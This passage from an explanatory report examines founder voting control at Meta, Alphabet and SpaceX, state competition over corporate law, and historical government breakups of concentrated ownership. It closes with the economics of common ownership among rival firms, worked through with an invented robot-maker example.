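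| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 46% | 82% |

Alphabet (2026) lists Page with 27.4 percent of the votes and Brin with 25.3 percent. (Renta puts their combined share at 90 percent, which is close to their share of the ten-vote stock but not of the votes.) If the two vote independently and every other holder is small, extending the power index to two blocks gives Page 27 percent of the power, Brin 23 percent and everyone else 50 percent. If they vote together, they have a majority and everyone else has no power. The table's stock figures leave out Alphabet's Class C shares, which carry no votes and make up about 45 percent of the total.

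Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry extra votes. In May 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. Its text, published in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, suggested phasing out the extra votes within seven years or another period that the board could justify. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1.31 billion votes in favour and 3.65 billion against, so the proposal got 26.5 percent. The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* calculates that support was 85.2 percent without Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes, assuming he cast all of them against.

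The same calculation reverses the result on only two other proposals, for an annual vote on executive pay and for publishing results by share class. The other seven would still have failed. Support for a report on oversight of AI data use rises from 10.2 to 32.9 percent, and support for one on human rights checks reaches only 13.6 percent. Meta's outside investors want the power to hold Zuckerberg to account, but there is little sign that they would use it to restrain the company's AI.

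Selling new shares to pay for AI would normally dilute a founder's votes. Hoffman (2026) explains in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that the non-voting stock Meta introduced in October 2026 lets Zuckerberg pay for acquisitions, recruit AI specialists or raise cash without diluting his votes. Facebook had dropped an earlier plan for non-voting shares in 2017, just before a trial in a shareholder lawsuit. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, puts Zuckerberg's share of the votes in November at 60.6 percent. Based on the April share counts, Meta could have issued about 1.2 billion ordinary shares, nearly half as many as it already had, before his share of the votes fell to 50 percent. Non-voting stock has no such limit. Doubling the total number of shares by issuing non-voting stock would cut his equity stake below 7 percent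 but leave his share of the votes unchanged.

Musk has invested far more in SpaceX, relative to its size, than the others have in their companies, and he has protected himself more thoroughly. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June share sale, states that holders of Class B stock, which carries ten votes per share, elect 51 percent of the board on their own. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns 91.6 percent of the class. Fortune (2026) quotes fund overseers who complained that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his job only if he votes against himself.

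Musk's holding includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that he will fully earn only if SpaceX meets performance and other conditions. He can already vote them, and they carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company. He could sell most of his stock and stay in charge, because Class B shares generally become ordinary shares when their owner sells them, so the class shrinks as he sells. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept theirs, Musk would need only slightly more than that, about 3.6 percent of SpaceX's total stock, to choose most of the board. Shares keep their extra votes in certain transfers to family members and approved entities, so control could outlast him.

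Nasdaq does not require a company with a majority shareholder to have a mostly independent board or independent committees for pay and nominations. SpaceX intends to use some of these exemptions, although its audit committee must still be independent.

Control of SpaceX now includes control of a leading AI developer, xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. xAI makes the Grok models and had bought the social network X a year earlier. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, the same conflict of interest that Larkfield's founder had. SpaceX also rents about 325,000 AI chips to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. After the first three months, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Musk can take a large amount of computing power away from a rival without anyone else's vote. He doesn't hold a majority of the votes at Tesla, but Mullick (2026),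 in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*, reports that a merger could give him one in the combined company.

### States compete for the companies that insiders control

An American company can choose which state's corporate law applies to it, wherever it does business, and it pays fees to that state. William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, argued in 1974 that this makes states compete to please managers. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares governed by lax law, so a company that needs money has a reason to choose good law. Winter's argument holds up fairly well for new investors, who can read the prospectus before they buy, but much less well when a controller changes the rules afterwards.

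Delaware has long been the most popular state for incorporation, and its judges have been relatively willing to question controllers. In January 2024 one of them struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla, treating him as the company's controller although he owned only about 22 percent. The state's supreme court restored the package in December 2025. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas two weeks after the 2024 ruling. Renta reports that Musk and Zuckerberg both threatened to take companies elsewhere before Delaware rewrote its law in 2025.

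Under the new law, most deals between a company and its controller are safe from challenge if either a committee of independent directors or a majority of unconnected shareholders approves them. Courts previously required both approvals before they would stop reviewing whether such a deal was fair. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes no longer counts as a controller. This is close to the process that Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung describe. Zuckerberg owns 13.5 percent of Meta, but a threat from him to move the company would have as much influence as if he owned all of it.

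Supporters of the change say shareholder lawsuits punish honest deals. Larry Ellison, who owns about 40 percent of the software company Oracle, defeated a claim that he had made Oracle overpay for NetSuite, in which he also had a large stake. Renta notes that this took more than five years, a full trial and an appeal. The case was expensive, but it subjected the deal to scrutiny. When a judge dismisses a case at the start, the court never learns whether the price was fair.

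Texas went further in 2025 by letting listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of their stock, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX adopted the full 3 percent, which was worth about $53 billion at the price of its share sale. A federal court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company. SpaceX applies the same threshold to most shareholder proposals, and the proposer must also solicit holders of 67 percent of the votes. Under the federal rule that the SEC wants to rescind, shareholders have been able to submit a proposal after holding $25,000 of stock for a year. SpaceX also sends disputes to a Texas business court, with arbitration as a fallback. Dyck and Zingales found little sign of private benefits of control in the United States in the 1990s, but shareholders could sue more easily then.

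Nevada has long protected directors from personal liability unless they commit fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, and in 2025 it also narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has moved there and encourages others to follow. In February 2025 Delaware's supreme court allowed the controller of the travel company TripAdvisor to move it to Nevada without first proving that the move was fair to other shareholders. Meta is still a Delaware company, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve a move to Nevada.

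## What happened when governments broke up ownership on purpose?

Controlling owners seldom give up control by choice, so governments have sometimes split companies, removed the holding companies above them, or taken the shares and given them to other people. Much of the power has ended up with someone the governments did not intend to empower.

### Standard Oil's new companies and old owners

In the late nineteenth century, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil had up to 90 percent of America's capacity to refine crude oil into kerosene. From 1882, nine trustees held the shares of its companies and ran them together. An Ohio court ordered Standard to dissolve the trust in 1892. ABA Journal's *May 15 1911 Supreme Court Orders Standard Oil Breakup* describes how Standard pretended to comply by selling 64 of the companies to 20 others that it kept. It then regrouped under a holding company in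 New Jersey, the first state to give corporations general permission to own shares in one another.

On May 15, 1911, the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil of New Jersey, a holding company. It had to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. If Larkfield split this way into a hardware company and a software company, a founder with 20 percent of Larkfield would own 20 percent of both. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of Standard Oil of New Jersey, so he became a large shareholder in every successor. Most of the successors' share prices roughly doubled within a year, and the breakup made him richer.

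The successors were slow to compete. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 1917 that they still sold gasoline mostly in separate territories and had many of the same large shareholders. It suggested banning such common shareholding after a monopoly is broken up, but Congress did not pass a ban.

Giving each company its own managers still made a difference. Before the breakup, the Indiana company's chemists had a refining process that involved heating oil under dangerous pressure, and head office refused to pay for it. Once the Indiana board could decide alone, it approved the process, which roughly doubled the gasoline from each barrel.

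Ten years after the ruling, salaried managers ran the companies and the Rockefellers rarely intervened, though they could when they wanted to. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. campaigned to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana over his part in the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. The chairman controlled the company's proxy machinery and the Rockefeller interests held only about 15 percent of the stock, but Rockefeller won the shareholder vote by nearly two to one.

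Economists disagree about how much the breakup increased competition. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* points out that rivals such as Texaco and Gulf had emerged before the ruling, and Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 64 percent. This makes it hard to credit the court with the competition of the 1920s, when the successors began to enter one another's territories. But the breakup did give the Indiana company its own board, which competition from rivals could not have done.

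### The end of the American utility pyramids

Twenty-four years later Congress acted directly against holding companies. *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013) reports that 19 business groups controlled 90 percent of America's electricity generating companies by 1930. A local utility could largely escape its state's regulators by becoming the subsidiary of a holding company in another state. Public anger grew when Samuel Insull's heavily indebted pyramid of utility companies collapsed early in the Depression.

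The "death sentence" clause of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 let utilities stay under common control only if they formed a connected network, worked in a single industry such as gas or electricity, and had no more than two tiers of companies. The holding companies fought the Act in court, so the Securities and Exchange Commission could not enforce it in earnest until 1940, and the Supreme Court did not settle the last big challenge until 1946. The surviving utility groups averaged four tiers in 1940 and two in 1950. Electric Bond and Share, which had led the legal fight, did not finish its breakup until 1961 (Encyclopedia.pub).

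Some holding companies sold their subsidiaries, while others distributed the subsidiaries' shares to their own shareholders, as Standard Oil had done. Distributing shares dispersed control more than it had with Standard Oil, because many of the top holding companies had no large shareholder. By the 1950s the managers of separate regional utilities had most of the control, and state regulators could supervise them again, but customers still had only one supplier.

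Historians disagree about what happened outside the utilities. *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020) reports that business groups of all kinds controlled 55 percent of America's non-financial corporate assets in 1932, 45 percent in 1940 and 9 percent in 1950. Most groups were not in utilities, so the 1935 Act can't explain the whole decline. Kandel and his co-authors also credit a tax on dividends between companies, which Congress introduced in 1935 and later raised.

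The tax applied at every level of a pyramid. At an invented rate of 6 percent, $100 of profit that passed up through four levels would shrink to $78:

100 × 0.94⁴ ≈ 78

A parent that owned more than 85 percent of a subsidiary was exempt, so a family could avoid the tax by buying out most of the other shareholders. A family that did so gave up the main advantage of a pyramid, which is control over other people's money.

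Bank and Cheffins (2010), in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable*, reply that pyramids were already rare outside the utilities, and that the 1935 Act ended the utility pyramids with little help from the tax. Both sides agree that the Act worked on the utilities. Their dispute may come partly from definitions. Kandel and colleagues count any three listed companies under common control as a group, and the controlling stakes in their data averaged around 70 percent. Many of these groups were large, but they separated control from investment far less than the three-level pyramid in the last section.

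### Japan's families lost their shares to the public, then to the banks

The American occupation of Japan went further and took shares from their owners. Before the war, family-controlled pyramids of companies called zaibatsu, such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, controlled over a quarter of the country's capital assets. The occupation authorities held them partly responsible for Japanese militarism. From 1946 a liquidation commission took the shares of the families and their holding companies and sold them, often at low fixed prices. The commission and a few other agencies handled shares equal to more than 40 percent of all corporate assets in Japan. The authorities also banned holding companies and removed the pre-war managers.

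To prevent a new concentration of ownership, they gave priority to employees and people who lived near a company's plants, and they barred any individual from buying more than 1 percent of a company. Franks, Mayer and Miyajima (2014), in *The Ownership of Japanese Corporations in the 20th Century*, followed 45 large companies and found that the three largest shareholders together held an average of 32 percent in 1937 and 8 percent in 1950. Individuals owned about 70 percent of Japanese shares just after the sales.

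The dispersal did not last. Individuals began selling after the Tokyo Stock Exchange reopened in 1949, while banks and other companies bought. In a larger sample, Franks and colleagues found that insiders' share of the stock rose from 22 percent in 1950 to 50 percent in 1969. They count banks, other companies and directors as insiders, because these owners usually want something besides a financial return, such as a loan customer or a supply contract.

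Much of this was cross-shareholding, in which companies own small stakes in one another. Suppose ten companies each buy 6 percent of each of the other nine. No company has a shareholder with more than 6 percent, but friendly companies hold 54 percent of each one. An outsider who bought all the remaining shares would still be outvoted. The managers need little money to set this up, since each company receives about as much for its own shares as it pays for the others'. Control of this kind also doesn't show up in the usual measures of concentration. In 1960, the three largest holders in the 45 companies had only 18 percent.

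Many historians see cross-shareholding as a defence against takeovers. Raiders had bought into former zaibatsu companies in the early 1950s, and managers of companies from the same old group protected one another. Franks and his co-authors put more weight on finance. During the 1950s, indebted companies gave their lenders shares instead of repayment. In the 1960s, investment trusts holding many small savers' money collapsed after widespread market manipulation, and two rescue bodies bought 5 percent of all listed shares to support prices. The rescue bodies later sold more than a third of their holdings to insiders. At Toyota, insiders' share rose from 32 percent in 1964 to 62 percent in 1969. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since financial trouble explains why so many shares were for sale and fear of takeovers helps explain why managers wanted friendly buyers.

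By 1960 the zaibatsu families had permanently lost control of their companies, which had been the occupation's main political aim. Salaried managers ran the companies, and large banks lent to them and owned shares in them. The occupation authorities had considered breaking up the zaibatsu banks in 1948, but by then they were more worried about communism, so they left the banks nearly untouched.

### Vouchers in Russia and the Czech Republic

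After communism fell, governments had whole economies to sell to people with almost no savings. Russia and Czechoslovakia issued vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares in state firms.

Russia began giving every citizen a voucher in October 1992, but it gave firms' workers and managers first claim on shares. Under the most popular scheme, they could buy 51 percent of their own firm at a price based on book values, which inflation had made almost meaningless. By 1994 insiders owned around two thirds of the typical privatised company. Managers had great influence over the workers' shares because they decided who kept a job.

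The public's part of the programme went wrong in several ways. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, which wiped out most savings. Many Russians sold their vouchers for between $5 and $20. Few people knew what any firm was worth. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who worked on the programme, calculated that all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion at voucher auction prices. People who kept their shares had little protection, because companies often maintained their own shareholder registers and courts were slow or corrupt. In 1994 a Siberian aluminium smelter deleted a London trading group's stake from its register.

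Russia's best-known transfers of ownership used loans rather than vouchers. In late 1995 the government needed money, and a group of bankers offered to lend it some against shares in big oil and metals companies. Banks that organised the auctions for these loans also bid in them. In the auction for Norilsk Nickel, Vladimir Potanin's bank excluded a rival bid of $355 million and won with $170.1 million, $100,000 above the minimum. The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders then sold the shares to companies they controlled. The bankers backed Boris Yeltsin against a Communist challenger in the presidential election of June 1996, and they had good reason to fear that a Communist government would cancel the deals.

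Scholars still argue over this episode, known as loans for shares. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova (2000) blame fast privatisation without working courts, which left controllers free to take from minority shareholders. They describe how the oil company Yukos bought oil cheaply from its own subsidiaries, whose other shareholders lost the profit. Daniel Treisman (2010) replies that loans for shares covered only a few companies, several of which did well under their new owners, and that most of Russia's richest people got rich in other ways. He partly defends the economic results but does little to answer the complaint about power, because a few auctions can matter a great deal when they involve the country's most valuable exports. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found that in 2003, 22 private owners controlled about 40 percent of sales in the industries they studied.

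Ten years after the auctions, the state had taken much of that power back. Police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the controlling owner of Yukos, in 2003, and the state oil company Rosneft soon owned Yukos's main production unit. In 2005 the state gas company Gazprom paid $13 billion for about 73 percent of Sibneft, an oil company whose controlling stake had cost $100 million in 1995.

The Czech programme, which began in 1992 before Czechoslovakia divided, avoided several of Russia's mistakes. Citizens paid about a week's wages for a booklet of 1,000 points and bid for shares over several rounds, while officials adjusted the prices. Insiders got no guaranteed majority, and nobody could sell points for cash. But people could hand their points to investment funds, which received about 70 percent of the points in the first wave. Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with Harvard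 University, promised to pay back ten times the price of the booklet.

Each fund could own no more than 20 percent of a company, but a few funds acting together could still control one. Banks in which the state kept large stakes ran many of the biggest funds and also lent to the companies those funds held shares in. A fund's managers earned a modest annual fee but could make much more by having a company sell its assets cheaply to a business they owned. Economists took the word "tunnelling" from Czech descriptions of this practice. The country had no separate securities regulator until 1998.

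A 1997 study by Stijn Claessens, Simeon Djankov and Gerhard Pohl found that Czech firms with more concentrated ownership were more profitable, and attributed this partly to the funds. Robert Cull, Jana Matesova and Mary Shirley (2002) found that firms privatized through vouchers performed worse than firms with direct owners, and attributed this partly to looting. The later study is more convincing on the funds, because the earlier one covers years before much of the looting came to light.

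By the end of the 1990s the largest shareholder in a typical Czech voucher company held about half of it. Foreign banks had bought the main Czech banks by 2001. Petr Kellner, whose business began as a voucher fund, became the richest person in the country. Ownership became concentrated again in both countries, although Russia allowed people to sell their vouchers and the Czechs did not. But no group of Czech owners gained as much power over national politics as the Russian bankers had in 1996, perhaps because foreigners bought so much of the economy and the country had no oil or nickel to compete for.

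### Israel put a limit on pyramids

Israel acted against its pyramids without a war or a revolution. A government committee found that 24 business groups controlled companies worth 68 percent of the stock market in 2010, and that one group had seven layers of companies (Botosh, 2020, *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law*). The groups owned insurers, phone companies and supermarkets, and some had bought newspapers and television channels. Large protests in 2011 over the cost of living made reform popular.

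The committee at first wanted mainly to give minority shareholders more rights, but then decided to limit the pyramids themselves. The law that followed in December 2013 gave groups until the end of 2019 to cut their listed companies to two layers. After that date, nobody could control both a large financial institution and a large non-financial business. Officials who award licences for essential services such as ports or power must also consider how much of the whole economy the applicant already controls. Ordinary competition law deals with one market at a time, so it can miss a family with a moderate share of many markets.

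Hamdani and colleagues count 34 groups in 2008 and 13 in 2019. Excluding companies also listed abroad, the groups' share of the stock market fell from over 70 percent in 2010 to about 30 percent at the end of 2019. No pyramid with more than two layers remained.

These figures overstate how far control spread. The law directly affected 37 listed group companies, and in 21 cases the group kept the company by taking it off the stock market or merging it with another. The controlling family kept control of the business, but it had to buy out the other shareholders, so it could no longer do this with a small investment. Botosh reports that only 14 of the 29 companies that changed their ownership structure between 2013 and 2019 gave the law as the reason.

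Debt caused much of the rest of the breakup. Several groups had borrowed heavily and got into trouble after the financial crisis, while regulators limited how much banks could lend to them. The 20 largest groups of borrowers received 55 percent of bank credit in 2008 and 30 percent in 2017. Creditors took over some failing companies, and the largest group, IDB, passed to a new owner and was close to bankruptcy again by 2020.

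Pension funds, insurers and other institutional investors gained influence as their share of the market rose from 15.3 to 22.7 percent between 2013 and 2019. This shift was much smaller than the one to Japanese banks, and Israel capped how much of a company such institutions could own. Six years is too short to show whether the families will rebuild.

### Why some dispersal lasted

The people who received shares in Japan and Russia were often poor, so they tended to sell them. Japan's 1 percent cap applied only to the original sale, not to later purchases. The Czech ban on selling points no longer applied once people had exchanged them for shares. Current proposals to give citizens shares in AI companies face the same problem. A permanent ban on sales would keep the shares dispersed, but it would stop people from using their wealth or leaving a badly run company. A permanent cap on how much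 anyone may own seems better, since it limits concentration while letting people sell. The cap would have to count allies' stakes together, or ten allied companies could get around it by holding 6 percent each.

Dispersed owners also need someone to act for them, and whoever does so can take control in their place. Japan broke up the families' holdings but left the banks intact, and the Czechs let bank-controlled funds collect the public's voucher points. Roe argued that American law kept banks and investment companies from taking over the role families had played, so power passed to corporate managers.

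Whether a small shareholding is worth keeping depends partly on courts and regulators. Edward Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Andrei Shleifer (2001) compared the Czech Republic with Poland, which had a strict securities regulator from the start. Polish companies raised new money on the stock market, whereas hundreds of Czech companies left theirs and hardly any raised money on it. In Japan, however, small investors left even though the law had improved. Franks and colleagues score its legal protection of shareholders at one out of six before the war and five out of six afterwards. They argue that investors before the war had relied on the reputations of the zaibatsu families and other prominent businessmen, and that the reformers removed these without putting anything trustworthy in their place. Securities firms cheated their customers in the 1950s and 1960s despite the stronger legal protection.

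Results differed most clearly between countries that limited rebuilding and those that didn't. After its 1997 financial crisis, South Korea required better accounts and more independent directors at its family groups, but it did not break them up and even lifted a ban on holding companies. Samsung's assets grew by 570 percent between 2001 and 2017, while the Korean economy grew by 170 percent. Part of Samsung's growth came from its success in electronics, so policy failure does not explain all of it. Hamdani and his co-authors conclude that governments need long-lasting rules aimed at the groups themselves, though they call this tentative because they studied only four countries.

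Such limits work only while they remain law. Congress repealed the 1935 Act in 2005. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had invested heavily in the utility group MidAmerican Energy but kept its voting stake to about 10 percent because of the Act. In February 2006, the day after the repeal took effect, Berkshire converted its other shares into voting stock and held 83 percent of the votes.

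## What happens to competition when rivals share the same owners?

Standard Oil's successors were slow to compete while they still had many of the same large shareholders. Index funds have brought back this shared ownership on a larger scale, because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street own large stakes in companies that compete with one another. If the same people own two airlines, a fare war costs them money whichever airline wins. According to the common ownership hypothesis, firms take this into account and compete less, even if nobody tells them to.

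### How much a firm counts its rival's profit

Economists measure this incentive with a profit weight, which is how much a firm counts one dollar of a rival's profit relative to a dollar of its own. The standard model assumes that managers try to please their shareholders, and that shareholders care about everything they own. Vravosinos (2025), in *Corporate control under common ownership*, sets out the formula. For each shareholder of a firm, let *v* be their share of the control over it, *x* their share of its profits and *y* their share of the rival's profits. The firm's weight on the rival is

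*k* = sum of (*v* × *y*) / sum of (*v* × *x*)

where both sums run over all the firm's shareholders. At a weight of 0 the firm ignores the rival's profit, and at 1 it behaves as if the two had merged. Most studies assume that control is proportional to ownership, so that *v* equals *x*.

Suppose an investor owns 10 percent of Larkfield, the invented robot maker, and 10 percent of Brackwell, its only rival. Everyone else has a tiny stake in one or the other. The top sum is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The bottom sum is the same plus a negligible amount for the small holders, so Larkfield's weight on Brackwell is about 1. If a founder owned 30 percent of Larkfield and none of Brackwell, the bottom sum would be 0.01 + 0.09 and the weight would fall to 0.1. If the founder had a majority of the votes, and therefore full control, the weight would fall to zero.

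An investor with a tenth of the shares can determine a company's priorities in this model because the formula multiplies each small holder's tiny share of control by an equally tiny share of the profits. Nine hundred people with 0.1 percent each own 90 percent of Larkfield, but together they add only 0.0009 to the sum in the formula's denominator. Vravosinos thinks it is also plausible that small shareholders have some influence as a group, which most versions of the model rule out. The model doesn't account for the possibility that an investor with a lot of Brackwell stock would try harder to influence Larkfield.

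*Common Ownership*, a survey for competition lawyers by Ederer and Tecu (2025), cites a 2021 study by Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson. They calculated the weight that shared owners would, in theory, lead one S&P 500 company to put on another's profits relative to its own. The average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. Most pairs of S&P 500 companies are not competitors, so the figure shows potential rather than actual harm.

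Common ownership is unusually high in the United States. *Common Ownership Around the World* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2026) covers 61,649 companies in 49 countries. In 2019 the average weight between two listed companies was 0.16 in the United States, 0.04 in Britain and 0.01 in Germany, where families and other large holders own more of the stock. Among the largest third of American companies, the average was 0.52. The Big Three accounted for about 85 percent of the overall American average. China's average was 0.10, and the common owner there is mostly the state.

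### Two firms with the same owners

A simple model of two competing firms shows what the weight does to prices. Larkfield and Brackwell make identical robots at a cost of *c* each, and the price is *a* minus the total number they produce. Each firm chooses its output, taking the other's as given. Larkfield produces *q*₁ and Brackwell *q*₂, so Larkfield maximises its own profit plus *k* times Brackwell's:

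(*a* − *c* − *q*₁ − *q*₂)(*q*₁ + *kq*₂)

Larkfield's best choice satisfies

*a* − *c* − 2*q*₁ − (1 + *k*)*q*₂ = 0

If Brackwell has the same weight, both firms produce the same amount, which is

*q* = (*a* − *c*) / (3 + *k*)

Under perfect competition, the price would fall to cost and total output would be *a* − *c*. Two firms produce two thirds of that if they ignore each other's profits, and half of it, as a monopoly would, if each gives the other's profits a weight of 1. The table sets *a* at 100 and *c* at 40, with prices in thousands of dollars, so perfect competition would mean 60 robots at $40,000 each.

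| Profit weight | Output of each firm | Total output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| 0.5 | 17.1 | 34.3 | 65.7 |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 70 |

As the weight rises from 0 to 1, customers pay a sixth more for each robot, and each firm's profit rises from $400,000 to $450,000. The firms need not meet or agree on anything for this to happen, because each has less reason to take customers from the other.

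If the founder with 30 percent lowers Larkfield's weight to 0.1 while Brackwell's stays at 1, then in the model Brackwell stops making robots, Larkfield makes 30 and the price is again 70. So one founder who wants to compete is not enough to restore competition. But hardly anyone would expect a real company to close because its shareholders also own a rival, which is a good reason to doubt that firms apply the weights in full.

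### Azar's trilemma

In *The Common Ownership Trilemma*, Azar (2020) argues that an economy can't have diversified investors, companies that serve their shareholders and competition all at once. If everybody owned a slice of the whole stock market, all companies would have the same shareholders. Companies that served those shareholders would then act like a single monopoly covering the entire economy. Any two of the three goals are compatible, but only by giving up the third.

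Investors could give up some diversification. If some owned shares only in American Airlines and others only in Delta, each airline's shareholders would want it to win customers from the other. These investors would take on more risk, because they would lose heavily if their airline went bankrupt. The added risk is much smaller for investors who can still own one company in every industry.

Companies could also serve their shareholders less closely. Azar finds that common ownership has less effect when managers are entrenched, but that the effect disappears only when shareholders' disapproval cannot harm managers at all. A founder like Mark Zuckerberg, with most of his wealth in one company, has little reason to compete less aggressively with its rivals, but the voting control that lets him ignore diversified shareholders also makes him hard to remove.

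The remaining option is to accept weak competition and deal with the results, for example by regulating prices as governments do for electricity. Regulators then need to know a great deal about each industry's costs, and companies have a strong reason to capture the regulators. Shareholders are also customers who want low prices, but Joseph Farrell showed in 1985 that this fully offsets their interest in high profits only if everyone owns shares in the same proportion to what they buy. American share ownership is so unequal that most people would lose more through higher prices than they gained in dividends.

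Letting savers decide how their fund votes would not remove the effect of common ownership, since anyone who holds an index fund also owns part of rival airlines. It could even strengthen the effect if savers noticed this and voted to raise the airlines' combined profits.

### Do airline fares rise with common ownership?

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu published the first major test in 2018. Different airlines serve different routes, so the overlap between competitors' owners varies by route. It also changes from quarter to quarter as investors trade. The economists compared these changes with changes in fares on the same route.

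The study used a modified Herfindahl index. The standard index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a route split evenly between two airlines scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The modified version adds points when competitors share owners, and would give the evenly split route 10,000 if one investor fully controlled both airlines. On the average route in 2014, common ownership added about 2,000 points. American merger guidelines at the time presumed that a merger in a highly concentrated market would be harmful if it added more than 200 points.

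Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated that common ownership made airline fares 3 to 7 percent higher on the average route. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, Barclays Global Investors, because the reasons for the deal had nothing to do with airlines. The deal combined the two managers' airline holdings, which increased common ownership more on some routes than others. Fares rose more on the routes where common ownership increased most.

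The main criticism is that the modified index depends on market shares as well as ownership. Suppose an airline finds a way to save fuel, cuts its fares and wins more passengers. Its market share changes, so the index changes too, although nobody has bought or sold airline stock. A link between the index and fares may therefore be a link between market shares and fares. Two groups of economists, led by Pauline Kennedy in 2017 and Patrick Dennis in 2022, argued that this problem could explain the whole result. Studying the BlackRock deal answers only part of their objection.

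Instead of using the index, later researchers have mostly modelled how passengers choose flights and what flights cost, then estimated which profit weights best explain the airlines' behaviour. Park and Seo (2019) got results consistent with the original study. Azar and Ribeiro (2022) also found that airlines give weight to their rivals' profits, but much less than the ownership formula implies. Ruiz-Pérez (2019) found that airlines apply the full weights when deciding which routes to enter, but set fares as if they cared only about their own profits.

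Together, these studies suggest that shared ownership is likely to have some effect on airlines but unlikely to have the full effect. In the two-firm example, a weight of 0.1 raises the price by about 2 percent, which would still matter in a large industry.

### Other industries

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson applied the same kind of model to breakfast cereal, another industry with a few large companies and many shared owners. The assumption that each company maximises only its own profit fit cereal prices better than the assumption that it puts the full weights on its rivals' profits. The study could not rule out smaller positive weights, so it is strong evidence against the textbook version of the hypothesis but not against a weaker one.

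Results for banks conflict. Azar, Sahil Raina and Schmalz found that banks with more owners in common paid savers lower interest, while Serafin Grundl and Jacob Gramlich found no significant link. Other studies link common ownership to higher prices for seeds and hospital care. Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2020) compared many industries and found no consistent relationship between common ownership and profits or prices. Ederer and Tecu give little weight to such comparisons, because industries differ in too many other ways. Their survey probably makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is, because it concentrates on studies that found harm and Tecu co-wrote the original airline study.

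Masulis reports in *Does Common Ownership Raise Antitrust Concerns?* that companies with more common ownership were no more likely to face competition lawsuits from the government or consumers, and if anything faced fewer. This is useful evidence against the idea that shared owners organise illegal cartels. It has much less bearing on the main hypothesis, which is that each company competes less on its own initiative, without breaking the law.

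Common ownership may do more to keep new competitors out than to soften competition between existing ones. When the patent on a drug expires, a company that makes cheap generic copies can enter the market. Suppose it would earn $10 million by entering and the maker of the branded drug would lose $100 million. The generic company will stay out if it values each dollar of the branded company's profit at more than 10 cents of its own. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2025) found that generic companies were significantly less likely to enter when they had more owners in common with the branded company. Xie and Gerakos (2020) found that generic and branded companies with more owners in common were also more likely to settle lawsuits over the validity of the patent.

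Common ownership may also weaken competition through the way companies pay their chief executives. A chief executive with a lot of stock has a strong reason to cut costs and take customers from rivals, while one with a generous fixed salary has less reason to. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz (2023) found that chief executives' wealth depended 10.5 percent less on performance at companies at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at companies at the 25th. The link also appeared when common ownership rose because a competitor had joined the S&P 500 and index funds had to buy its shares. If these pay arrangements make companies wasteful, customers pay higher prices without the companies earning higher margins, so the harm would not show up in a study of margins.

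### Wages, automation and research

Companies that compete for staff can also hire less when they share owners, because one company's hiring raises local wages, including those its rival pays. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues studied mergers between American asset managers from 1990 to 2010 that gave companies a shared owner. If the companies hired in the same local labour market, the annual chance that one would produce an automation patent rose by 3.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 43 percent, and employment growth slowed by 3.8 percentage points a year. Neither change occurred where the companies hired in different places, which makes it unlikely that the asset managers had simply picked companies that were about to automate.

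Azar, Qiu and Sojourner (2022) also found that common ownership reduced average earnings, but with higher total employment. Both studies suggest that common ownership weakens workers' bargaining power, but their findings on the number of jobs conflict.

Common ownership can encourage or discourage research. A company whose discoveries help its rivals normally does too little research, because it gets only part of the benefit. Owners who also hold shares in those rivals get the rest, so they have a reason to want more research. If a new product mainly takes customers from a rival, the same owners have a reason to want less. In a 2025 study, Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz found that common ownership was associated with more innovation among companies that used similar technology and less among companies that sold similar products.

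Ederer and Pellegrino (2025) estimate that common ownership of listed American companies destroyed between 3.5 and 13.2 percent of the total gains to buyers and sellers in 2021, depending on how much influence large shareholders have over managers. The calculation assumes that companies take their shareholders' other investments into account, and the cereal study is a reason to treat the result as an upper limit.

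### How would the owners do it?

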